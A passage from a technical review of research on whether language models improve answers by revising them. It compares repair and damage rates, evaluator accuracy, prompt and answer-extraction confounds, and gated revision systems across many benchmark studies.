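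Huang and colleagues also compared multi-agent debate with majority voting. In the debate, three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's answers to GSM8K problems and revised their own. Debate scored 83.2 percent with six total responses and 83.0 percent with nine, while majority voting over the same numbers of independent responses scored 85.3 and 88.2 percent. This comparison did not include plain self-revision. In their main test, though, self-revision with a later version of GPT-3.5 used five calls per GSM8K question and ended at 74.7 percent, while voting over only three responses scored 82.5 percent.

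### Newer models and more checkable tasks

In June 2026, Stav and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which revision was more likely to help. The clearest example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The model receives a list of clauses, such as "x1 is true or x4 is false", and has to set every variable to true or false so that all the clauses hold. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the clauses.

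Revision improved all five models' scores on the 234 SAT problems. Mistral Large went from 34.6 to 65.0 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6 to 93.6, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97 to 100. On average, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors. At most 2.1 percent of all items went from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25 percent on the other question sets for which Stav and colleagues report all four outcomes.

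Including the other question sets and three word games, the study makes 35 comparisons of a model with and without revision. Scores rose with revision in 31 of them, and 19 of those increases were statistically significant. These results are very different from those of 2023, partly because of the choice of tasks.

To find out when revision helps, Stav and colleagues had two language models rate the 23 sub-tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, on how much reasoning they need and how easy their answers are to verify. The average gain from revision correlated with both verifiability (0.65) and reasoning (0.54). Revision lowered scores by 4.3 points on film recommendation, which rated low on both measures, and raised them by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, in which the solver deduces who owns what from a list of clues.

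The correlation between verifiability and improvement is real but loose. Dyck Languages, a bracket-matching task, had the highest verifiability rating but gained only 3.1 points. For Mistral Large and Gemini 3 Pro individually, the correlation was weak and not significant. The ratings are also model judgements of how checkable a task is, and nobody measured how well the models checked their own answers.

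In the game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in 98.7 percent of cases, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a warning sign. It isn't a reliable one, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85 percent of its clues and scored significantly better afterward.

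On Wordle, Mistral Large's score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though its revision rate was 0.0 percent. Revision can hardly have caused that drop, so differences of that size probably reflect variation between runs.

In April 2026, Liu and Meng tested seven models on harder-to-check material: GSM8K, the MATH competition problems, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several steps of inference. Revision raised accuracy by 3.4 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, left it unchanged for o4-mini, and lowered it for the other four, including GPT-5.

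Liu and Meng then changed the prompt to require the model to verify its answer before revising it. GPT-4o-mini's damage rate fell from 2 percent to zero, and its 6.2-point loss became a 0.2-point gain. A 2 percent damage rate can account for a loss of at most 2 points per round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. Since only the prompt changed, this is good evidence that damage was causing the loss. The new prompt stopped the model from spoiling correct answers but didn't make it noticeably better at fixing wrong ones, and Liu and Meng suspect that better repair needs training.

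They also report that a damage rate of about 0.5 percent separates the models that revision helps from those it harms. This isn't a general threshold, because the damage a model can sustain and still improve depends on its starting accuracy. At 95 percent accuracy, a model with a damage rate of 0.5 percent needs a repair rate of 9.5 percent to break even. A model that starts with few right answers can improve despite a much higher damage rate. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gained on Humanity's Last Exam while losing about three-quarters of its right answers.

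The widest comparison of methods is CorrectBench, which Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, ran on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. These are the average changes, in points, for some of the methods that use no outside tools:

| Method | CommonSenseQA | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCI | −3.7 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +1.4 |
| Chain-of-Verification | −1.4 | +5.8 | +4.2 | +18.9 |
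| Self-Refine | +1.1 | +5.3 | +6.7 | +22.1 |
| Reflexion without tools | −16.1 | −18.8 | −10.1 | +0.7 |

Chain-of-Verification has the model write and answer checking questions about its draft. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. On GSM8K, Self-Refine and Reflexion without tools differ by 24 points, so the choice of method clearly matters. When Tie and colleagues gave Reflexion external tools, its GSM8K result changed from a loss of 18.8 points to a gain of 3.4. They ran no significance tests, and with 100 questions a single model's score can easily be off by 4 points or more, so small differences in the table mean little.

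Tie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gain little from further revision because they already correct themselves while answering. Their main example, DeepSeek-V3, stayed close to its starting scores, but those were among the highest in the study, at 95.1 percent on GSM8K and 91.7 on HumanEval, so it had little room to improve whether or not it had already corrected itself. Another model in the same category, QwQ-32B, improved considerably on most datasets. It started at 63.4 percent on GSM8K, far below the 90.2 of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and such a low score from a reasoning model suggests a problem with how its answers were extracted for scoring.

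*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) uses Self-Refine as a baseline on 680 answers by four models. Self-Refine corrected 17.3 percent of the wrong answers and made 4.5 percent of the right ones wrong, raising accuracy by 8.1 points to 50.3 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the four models, corrected only 10 percent of its wrong answers. Plain revision is still useful on hard mathematics, but it leaves most errors in place.

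### Weak first prompts

In a before-and-after test, the measured effect of revision includes the effect of anything else that differs between the two passes, such as instructions that appear only in the second. Huang and colleagues found an example in the original Self-Refine experiments. The task was to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but this requirement was unclear in the first prompt. In the feedback prompt, the model was asked which concepts were missing.

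In Huang and colleagues' replication, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0 to 61.1 percent, using seven calls. They then added an instruction to include "\*ALL\*" of the concepts to the first prompt. With that prompt, a single call covered 81.8 percent, and revising the answer lowered coverage to 75.1 percent. The apparent benefit of revision came from an instruction that the first prompt should have included.

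CorrectBench has a similar problem on GSM8K, where a single call with a step-by-step prompt scored 92.0 percent, slightly above Self-Refine's 91.7. But on MATH, Self-Refine scored 6.7 points above the plain prompt, while the step-by-step prompt scored 2.5 points below it.

Stav and colleagues knew of the risk and kept new information about the task out of their revision prompts. However, the first and revision prompts still ask for different procedures. On SAT, the first prompt asks the model to analyse the formula and give an assignment, while the revision prompt tells it to check every clause one by one. On the open-ended BIG-Bench questions, the first prompt calls the model "a precise short-answer engine", while the revision prompt asks for a new solution with reasoning. Some of the gain may therefore come from reasoning that the first prompt discouraged. Adding the same checking instructions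 to the first prompt would show how much.

Stav and colleagues also excluded any case in which the model timed out, stalled or refused to answer. This is reasonable when comparing reasoning, but an evaluation of a deployed system would have to count cases where the model returns no revision.

### Tests that revise only one kind of answer

A test can also use oracle labels to choose its questions. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* collects a model's wrong answers and asks the model to fix only those. GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8 percent of them without hints, and a Claude model repaired 29.1 percent. These repair rates are valid, but the test leaves out answers that were already correct. It therefore cannot measure how often revision makes a correct answer wrong, or show whether revising every answer would raise the score.

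The same limit applies to the study's detection figures. GPT-3.5 labelled 81.5 percent of its wrong answers as wrong, while the Claude model labelled only 10.1 percent. A model that labelled every answer wrong would score 100 percent on this measure. Despite the gap, the two models' repair rates were nearly equal. This fits the earlier gift-bag example, where GPT-3.5 reached the right total without identifying its mistake.

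Reitich used the opposite restriction, having a model revise 357 short Python programs that already passed their tests. The revisions broke 28 of the programs (8 percent), or 100 (28 percent) when the model also received a helper file written by another model. Since there were no failing programs to repair, these figures are damage rates only. They show how much extra material in the prompt can raise the damage rate when the task and the reviser stay the same.

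### Unreadable answers

Most benchmarks use a program to extract the final answer from the model's text. If the text stops early or has the wrong format, the program finds no answer and marks the response wrong. A second pass may only supply an answer the program can read, but the test will still count this as a correction.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how often this happens. They split each change in accuracy into three parts that add up exactly to the total:

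- the content part, from questions where the program could read both answers
- format recovery, from questions where it could read only the revised answer
- format loss, from questions where it could read only the first answer

Their main experiment covers 29 combinations of model and task, with models of 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen3.5-9B appeared to gain 14.5 points from revision. Format recovery, where an unreadable answer becomes readable, accounted for 13.8 of those points, and changes in content accounted for 0.7. Gemma-4-12B gained 4 points on MMLU and 3 on MATH without changing any answer that was readable both before and after revision.

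Formatting can also produce a false loss. In an early version of the experiment, the prompts marked the answer's place with a bracketed placeholder, which the models sometimes copied instead of filling in. The revision prompt also encouraged long reworkings that ran out of space before reaching an answer. Under these prompts, revision lowered Qwen3.5-2B's MMLU score by 5.3 points. After Chen and colleagues fixed the prompts, revision raised it by 8.0 points. Changes of content accounted for only +0.4 and −2.3 points of these results, respectively. Formatting doesn't explain every early loss, however. The same model lost 21.3 points on GSM8K under the old prompts, and about 9 of those came from changes of content.

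An unreadable first answer may also have been wrong, and revising it into a readable right answer would then be a real repair. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the text the models had already written and forced them to add a final letter or number, which made every answer readable. Where at least 8 percent of first answers had been unreadable, this closed a median 71 percent of the gap between the total change and the content part. Qwen3.5-9B's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 to 5.3 points. The remaining 5.3 points could be real repairs, or the forced ending could have acted as a small extra attempt at the question.

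A second pass does help a system whose answers often get cut off, but there are ways to get the answer with less compute. In a side test under the old prompts, Chen and colleagues added the words "Therefore, my final answer is" to Qwen3.5-4B's unreadable GSM8K answers. The model then gave the right answer in 63.5 percent of cases, compared with 19.2 percent for the full two-round revision.

They also tried a prompt from Li and colleagues, who had reported that GPT-3.5 improved on GSM8K when told to keep its answer if confident and update it otherwise. With Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy fell from 89.5 to 85.5 percent, then recovered to 88.2 after a further call to choose between conflicting answers. Accuracy fell partly because the prompt asks for the answer between double hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings. The original GPT-3.5 version is no longer available, so this doesn't refute the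 original result.

It is unclear how far the finding extends to the strongest models. Chen and colleagues tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, and the content part was zero in all five combinations. But 22 to 49 percent of the first answers were unreadable, more than in the main experiment, and four of the five combinations exceeded the study's own limit for unreadable answers. There were also exceptions among the smaller models, such as Qwen3.5-4B, which made a real gain of 3 points on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions.

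The same artefact may explain part of CorrectBench's largest gains. The average first score on GPQA was 18.6 percent, and three models scored below 10 percent. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing should give about 25 percent. If Tie and colleagues used that format, many first answers must have been missing or unreadable, and much of the 22-point gain from Self-Refine would come from putting answers into a readable format.

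### Reconciling the results

Revision raises accuracy only when a model starts below the break-even point r/(r + d). Where a study gives all four outcomes, it is possible to work out that point and compare it with the starting accuracy. All figures are percentages except the change, which is in points:

| Test | Starting accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
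| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT (Stav and colleagues) | 75.6 | 74 | 0 | 100 | +17.9 |
| Mistral Large, SAT (Stav and colleagues) | 34.6 | 50 | 6 | 89 | +30.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BIG-Bench multiple choice (Stav and colleagues) | 84.0 | 25 | 3.5 | 88 | +1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BIG-Bench multiple choice (Stav and colleagues) | 35.0 | 20 | 38 | 34 | −0.5 |
| Self-Refine, mathematics (*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*) | 42.2 | 17 | 4.5 | 79 | +8.1 |

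The two rows for Claude Haiku 4.5 show that the effect of revision depended on the task. On SAT, where the model could check its answers against the clauses, it changed none of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 38 percent on the multiple-choice questions. Revision went much better on SAT even though the model started with far more right answers there, which should have made a gain harder.

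Starting accuracy explains why similar correctors can give opposite results. With the Self-Refine rates in the last row, a model that starts at 42.2 percent accuracy gains 8.1 points. With the same rates, a model that starts at 95.5 percent, as GPT-4 did on GSM8K, would lose 3.5 points, close to the 4 points GPT-4 actually lost. The real rates would probably differ on easier questions, but the example shows that equally skilled correctors can produce a gain on hard problems and a loss on easy ones. Several of the reported losses, including GPT-4's, come from strong models on datasets where their accuracy was already very high.

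Stav and colleagues also found that starting accuracy had almost no correlation (0.05) with the gain across the BIG-Bench sub-tasks. This is consistent with the condition, under which gains fall as accuracy rises only if the repair and damage rates stay the same, and those evidently vary a lot between sub-tasks. Low accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the errors are fixable. A model may score badly because the task is beyond it, and then a second attempt will usually fail too.

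Neither factor accounts for Llama-2, which started at only 62 percent on GSM8K and still lost 18.5 points. It must have changed at least 30 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, and the milder result with the other prompt suggests that the wording caused much of the loss. Wording may also help explain why Chen and colleagues saw so few changes of content in their larger models. They told the model to fix errors if needed and otherwise keep the answer, whereas Stav and colleagues told theirs to act as a "strict, skeptical" critic before revising.

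## Experiments that vary the quality of the evaluator

A low repair rate can mean that a model does not notice its mistakes, or that it notices them and cannot fix them. Before-and-after tests usually measure only the combined result. To separate the two, researchers keep the corrector fixed and vary what they tell it about its errors. They may tell it that an answer is wrong, point to the faulty step, or explain the fault without revealing the correct answer. If the repair rate jumps with this information, finding mistakes was the main obstacle. If it stays low, fixing them is an obstacle too, and a better evaluator will help less.

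### The early case that finding is the bottleneck

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle and recorded where the first mistake, if any, occurred in each. Untrained people annotated four of the five tasks and agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 53 percent of the solutions.

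They then gave PaLM 2 the true location. It kept the steps before the mistake, rewrote the faulty step until it differed from the original, with at most eight tries, and finished the solution from there. As a control, they ran the same procedure from a randomly chosen step. The figures are percentages of the wrong answers repaired and of the right answers lost:

| Task | Repaired, true location | Repaired, random location | Lost, true location | Lost, random location |
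|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 24 | 12 | 11 | 16 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 44 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Logical deduction | 37 | 22 | 11 | 13 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18 | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| Matching brackets | 18 | 5 | 7 | 16 |

The true location multiplied repairs by between 1.7 and 3.5, which is good evidence that not knowing where the mistake was had held PaLM 2 back. But "can correct them" is a generous summary, since 56 to 82 percent of the wrong answers stayed wrong. (Right answers could be lost because some solutions reach the right answer despite a faulty step, and the procedure rewrote those too.)

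Tyen and colleagues also simulated evaluators that gave the true location of the mistake a set share of the time and a wrong one otherwise. On most tasks, the share of wrong answers repaired exceeded the share of right answers lost once the evaluator was 60 to 70 percent accurate. That threshold applies only to a model that starts with about half its answers right. On the shuffled-objects task, a model that started at 99 percent would drop to 92.8 percent even if the evaluator always gave the true location.

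*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) varied the evaluator. GPT-4 proposed solutions for up to 15 rounds, and either GPT-4 itself or a sound checker, a program that never misjudges a solution, decided when to stop. The checker uses the puzzle's rules and doesn't need a known answer, so a deployed system could use it.

In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it assigns colours so that no two linked points match, and in Blocksworld it plans how to restack blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised. There were 100 problems of each kind, and the scores are percentages solved:

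| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 judges itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Checker reports only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Checker names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Checker, same prompt repeated up to 15 times | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| GPT-4's false acceptance rate (m) | 10 | 7 | 19 | 0.5 |
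| GPT-4's false rejection rate (f) | 21 | 96 | 15 | 97 |

GPT-4's error rates as a judge explain much of the pattern. In graph colouring, it accepted 4 percent of correct solutions and 7 percent of wrong ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information about correctness. It was a much better judge in Blocksworld, the only domain where judging its own answers raised its score.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the detail of the feedback hardly matters, because repeating the original prompt until the checker accepted an answer did about as well as sending criticism. This holds in three of the domains, but in Blocksworld the model solved 87 problems when told its first error, compared with 60 when told only that its answer was wrong and 68 when the prompt was repeated. The criticism may be easier to use in Blocksworld because a plan fails at an identifiable action.

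Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2024 and concluded that the bottleneck in self-correction is generating feedback. They found wide agreement that models can refine answers when the feedback is reliable, but no convincing case in general tasks of a prompted model producing such feedback about its own answers. They made an exception for tasks that are unusually easy to verify, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

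Another of their examples was the Game of 24, where checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. But Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 rejected a fifth of the correct solutions, including some that it had correctly evaluated to 24. Language models can therefore struggle to verify answers that a program could check easily.

### Newer tests: fixing is a limit too

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether near-perfect feedback leads to near-perfect scores, as it should if finding errors were the only obstacle. The study covered nine tasks. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, along with a worked solution where one existed, and explained the solver's mistake without revealing the answer. The solver could try again up to ten times.

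Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what the models would have achieved if they had made full use of the feedback. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25 percent short. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, 63 to 100 percent of the remaining failures, depending on the dataset, occurred because the model did not apply clear and accurate feedback. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the failures, and human annotators agreed with it in 96 percent of the cases they checked.

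Richer feedback still helped a lot. Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3 percent on AIME when given explanations, but about 47 percent when told only that its answer was wrong. Some of the remaining failures were repeated answers. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those already tried raised scores, though not to the ceiling. Jiang and colleagues found no link between this resistance to feedback and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps, and they have no explanation for it.

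In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) told five models only whether their answers to four-option mathematics questions were right or wrong, then let them answer again. A model that dropped its first choice and guessed at random among the other three would repair 33 percent of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37 percent, while GPT-4o matched the guessing rate. Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B did worse than guessing, repairing only 17 percent each.

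Without being told which answers were wrong, the same models had revised their wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, but their scores had barely moved. They could detect many of their errors but not fix them. When the weaker models were told, much of their improvement came from leaving right answers alone. Tao and colleagues therefore argue that there is no single bottleneck, and the evidence supports them, because the obstacle differs between tasks and between models.

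The correction method also matters. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compares a method that works on tokens with one that works on whole thoughts. In both, the model is told that its answer is wrong but not where the error is. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model started at 21 percent on the hardest MATH problems and reached 32 percent with the token-level method and 49 percent with the thought-level one. A low repair rate after a model is told its answer is wrong may therefore be due to the correction method as much as to the model's ability.

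Some models have become better at finding errors, but they are still unreliable. On *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test using difficult mathematics, GPT-5 accurately identified the first wrong step, while the other models did worse. On the visual puzzles of *PRISM-Bench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 failed to find the first error in a flawed solution for 41 percent of the puzzles it had solved itself. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports that prompting a model to check whether each action is possible in the current state improves its plans, even without an external checker. The prompts spell out the checking procedure that GPT-4 had carried out badly in the earlier planning tests.

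### Do weaker models correct more of their errors?

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (January 2026), Yin Li divides self-correction into detecting that an error exists, locating it and correcting it. Li tested three models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and reports that the most accurate model repaired the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the "Accuracy-Correction Paradox".

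| | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Errors | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Errors detected | 57% | 82% | 10% |
| Errors repaired without a hint | 17% | 27% | 29% |
| Errors repaired with a hint about the location | 27% | 15% | 13% |

The evidence for the paradox is weak. DeepSeek repaired 5 of only 30 errors, so its true repair rate could plausibly be from 6 to 35 percent, a range that includes the rates of both other models. The models were also correcting errors on different problems, because DeepSeek failed only a few problems, while the weaker models also failed many easier ones. A fair comparison would have all three models correct errors on the same problems.

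Tao and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the two most accurate models repairing the largest shares of their errors. Tao's DeepSeek-R1 was about as accurate as Li's DeepSeek model but repaired 41 percent of its errors, compared with 17 percent for Li's. The difference in design may explain much of this gap, because Tao and colleagues told the model its answer was wrong, whereas Li only asked it to check. A strong model that is confident in its answer may repeat it when asked to check.

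Li also states that hints about an error's location hurt all the models, but DeepSeek repaired 8 errors with hints and 5 without. Li's findings don't contradict Tyen and colleagues' result, because the models generated the hints themselves and could point to the wrong step. They suggest that giving a model the wrong location can be worse than giving it none.

### A reliable solver with an unreliable judge

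Many systems combine a trustworthy tool with a model that interprets its output. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (April 2026) had models translate logic puzzles, planning problems and questions about rules with exceptions into answer set programming, a language for stating logical rules. A solver ran each program and returned its solution or an error message. The model then either rewrote the program (UPDATE) or accepted it (PASS).

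Average accuracy across five models was 54.6 percent without revision and 78.0 percent with it. OpenAI's o4-mini gained the most, rising from 36.6 to 82.3 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 83.7 to 93.9 percent, but it fell from 97.5 to 93.8 percent on the set of questions about whether a conclusion is possible under the rules.

The kinds of error that remained show where the gain came from. These are counts for the four reasoning models on three sets of puzzles:

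| Fault in the final program | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 360 | 18 |
| Runs out of time | 17 | 9 |
| Gives a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |
| Has no solution | 116 | 104 |

Revision nearly eliminated programs that didn't compile, an error the solver always reports. The other two large groups, in which the program runs but misstates the puzzle, totalled 233 before revision and 231 after. Some of those 231 programs probably failed to compile at first, and their logical faults appeared only after the model fixed the syntax. The solver can't check whether a program describes the right puzzle, so the model has to judge that itself.

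Of the programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted as correct, 5 percent gave wrong answers, and for DeepSeek V3 the figure was 37 percent. Ishay and Lee call this the false-accept rate, but it is a share of the accepted programs, so it does not measure m. The experiment also didn't test revision without the solver's output, so we can't tell how much of the 23-point gain came from the feedback rather than from extra attempts.

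### Good verdicts and good guidance

An evaluator in a refinement loop decides whether to accept an answer and gives the corrector feedback on what to change. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, June 2026) separated these two functions in a study of TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. A model received a drawing's code and an instruction, such as to remove the teeth from a shark. An evaluator scored the result and commented on it, and the loop ended at a perfect score or after five versions. Human annotators then judged which drawings were perfect.

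Two artificial evaluators served as controls. One rejected every drawing with the same sentence, "The customization is not applied, please apply it." The other gave a score but no guidance. The score was based on how closely the drawing resembled versions that the annotators had already rated perfect, so it was a form of oracle feedback, much better than the verdict an ordinary evaluator could give.

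Qwen3-VL-30B, the weaker corrector, started with 20 to 24 perfect drawings out of 100. It reached 33 to 36 with informative feedback from Gemini 3 Flash, but only 28 to 30 with either control. Gemini, the stronger corrector, started at about 75. It gained about 2 drawings with its own visual feedback and lost some with the fixed sentence, but reached 85 with the score alone. Reux and colleagues conclude that guidance matters most for weak models and an accurate verdict matters most for strong ones.

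Starting accuracy explains part of this. An evaluator that rejects everything is the same as having no gate. Revision then helps only if r/d exceeds the odds that a drawing was already perfect, which were about 0.3 for Qwen and 3 for Gemini. On harder drawings, Gemini would start with fewer perfect results, so it would probably need less protection from needless revision.

The ordinary evaluators accepted too many imperfect drawings. When Qwen judged its own work, about 70 percent of the drawings it accepted were not perfect. Gemini's best F1 score, which combines the share of accepted drawings that are perfect with the share of perfect drawings accepted, was 0.815. F1 can be high even when an evaluator rejects nothing, since one of the more elaborate evaluators in the study scored 0.75 at a threshold that accepted every drawing.

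Reux and colleagues also read 138 individual revisions to see what made feedback useful. In cases that ended in a perfect drawing, the feedback generally identified the fault precisely, specified how to change it, covered everything that needed fixing and kept to the original instruction. For example, if a model removes a shark's fins instead of its teeth, feedback that the drawing looks wrong helps little. It has to specify that the teeth are still there and that the fins should be restored. Even accurate feedback often had no effect, because Qwen only reformatted the code or added comments.

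### What each kind of mistake does to a loop

A false acceptance ends the loop while the answer is still wrong. Even a low false acceptance rate can do serious harm when most answers are wrong. In the Game of 24, only 5 of GPT-4's 100 first answers were right. At the error rates Stechly and colleagues measured, GPT-4 would accept about 4 of those 5 and about 10 of the 95 wrong ones. Most loops that stopped at the first check would therefore stop on a wrong answer, even though the false acceptance rate was only 10 percent.

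When an evaluator rejects a correct answer, the answer may be revised needlessly, and inaccurate criticism can make the revision more likely to introduce an error. In graph colouring, GPT-4's criticism often cited edges that did not exist, which could lead the corrector to change a valid solution.

Repeated false rejections can also prevent a loop from ever accepting a right answer. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 96 percent of right solutions. If each check were independent, a right solution would have only about a 48 percent chance of passing within 15 checks, even if the corrector never changed it. In practice the corrector did change its solutions, and many loops had a worse one when they ran out of rounds.

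False acceptances did more harm than false rejections in the thousand-question example, where the evaluator seldom rejected right answers, but false rejections did most of the harm in graph colouring. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. When Tyen and colleagues asked models to judge every step separately, the models flagged far more solutions that contained no mistake, since each extra judgement is another chance of a false alarm.

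### Planted and disclosed errors

These experiments need errors that the researchers already know exist or can already locate. Some studies plant errors in correct answers, but planted errors can be easier for a model to fix than its own. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares 2,000 answers with planted errors and 1,000 with naturally occurring ones. Without feedback, the larger of two models fixed 86 percent of the planted errors and 70 percent of the natural ones, while the smaller model fixed 43 and 26 percent. The two sets may differ in other ways, but using only planted errors would have made both models look better at correcting errors without feedback.

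The type of fault also matters. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked for planted errors in reasoning about images. Omissions were hardest for all six to detect, probably because a missing step leaves no text to check. An experiment that plants only wrong numbers or contradictions would miss this weakness.

Models also react differently to an error depending on whose it appears to be. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that on one of its datasets, models produced 180 percent more words that signal a correction, such as "wait", when an error came from outside than when it appeared in their own output. This makes the results of Tao and colleagues harder to interpret, because their ordinary revision prompt presented the model's earlier answer as another annotator's.

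Tyen and colleagues used a model's real errors, which avoids the problems of planting errors but not those of disclosing them. Telling the corrector where an error is also tells it that there is one, and their procedure then forced it to write something different. The simulated evaluators also had an advantage over real ones because they missed errors at random, whereas a real evaluator can consistently miss certain kinds of error.

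## Systems with a separate evaluator that decides when to revise

Prompted models often misjudge their own answers, so some developers let a separate evaluator decide whether to revise. Five such systems, published from 2023 to 2026, differ mainly in the evaluator's input: a finished answer, the agreement among dozens of answers, the probabilities behind each token, or a checklist for the task. All five leave the answering model unchanged, although developers can also train that model to make the decision.

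To find out whether a gate helps, researchers can compare the system with one that revises no answers and one that revises all of them. A gate that picked answers to revise at random would, on average, score between the two, so a gate that scores above both is choosing better than chance. In replays of saved answers, some gates choose no better than chance.

### Judging a finished answer

ART, an early system from 2023, uses a trained model called the Asker to decide whether to revise. To build it, Shridhar and colleagues first fine-tuned a small Llama model on worked solutions to the training problems. They then collected five attempts at each problem from a larger model, labelled them right or wrong, and trained the Asker to list a problem's subquestions before answering yes or no on revision. At run time, the Asker generates subquestions and triggers a revision if the solution leaves any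 of them unanswered. The model that revises the solution usually receives the subquestions too. The Truster, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions, then scores the original and revised solutions and returns the better one.

In one problem, a customer with $4 in rewards and a coupon worth twice as much buys $43 of goods. The answering model subtracted only the $8 coupon, got $35, and confirmed that answer when told to review its work. The Asker's subquestions included one about the value of the rewards, which the solution had skipped, and the revision subtracted both amounts.

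These are the results with a 13-billion-parameter Asker, in percent:

| Answering model and dataset | First answers | Model revises on its own judgement | Asker decides | Truster then chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, GSM8K | 59.7 | 59.8 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 77.7 | 78.5 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 91.9 | – | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| Llama 70B, StrategyQA | 74.5 | 75.2 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
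| ChatGPT, StrategyQA | 73.6 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 75.9 |

On StrategyQA, the corrector also received relevant facts from the dataset, which a deployed system would have to look up. The Truster added almost nothing there, and Shridhar and colleagues think this is because it is hard to rank two factual claims without knowing the facts.

Subquestions could improve both the decision to revise and the revision itself. One comparison separates these effects by leaving subquestions out of the revision prompt. ChatGPT reached 80.9 percent on GSM8K when a 7-billion-parameter Asker decided which answers to revise, and 78.2 percent when ChatGPT decided for itself. Most of that 2.7-point difference must come from a better choice of answers to revise.

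For both ChatGPT and Llama 70B, revising every GSM8K answer without a gate scored lower than revising none, and revising about 30 to 35 percent scored highest. Selecting answers at random would not produce a peak in the middle. The gate also needed the subquestions, because an Asker trained to output only yes or no never triggered a revision.

The revised solution had the same final answer as the original in about 80 percent of cases, so the Truster's choice between them could affect accuracy only in the remaining fifth. The 13-billion-parameter Asker sent 36 percent of Llama 70B's answers for revision. If the 80 percent figure applies to those, revision changed only about 7 percent of all answers, for a net accuracy gain of 3 points.

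### Agreement among many answers

Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICORE*, based the decision on 40 solutions to each problem instead of one. Their system, MAgICoRe, uses two reward models. An outcome reward model scores each complete solution, and a process reward model scores every step. The gate then makes two checks:

- whether solutions with the most common final answer score at least as well as the average solution
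- whether the support for different answers is concentrated on a few of them

For the second check, the gate computes each answer's share p of the total reward and then the entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is higher when the reward is spread more evenly across answers. It converts H into a confidence of σ(2(1 − H)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The check passes if the confidence is at least 0.5, meaning H is at most 1. This is lenient, since even an equal split between two answers passes.

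A check fails if it fails with either reward model. If both checks fail, the system treats the problem as hard and revises its solutions. Otherwise, it returns the answer with the most reward-weighted votes, so it doesn't revise a wrong answer that nearly all 40 solutions share.

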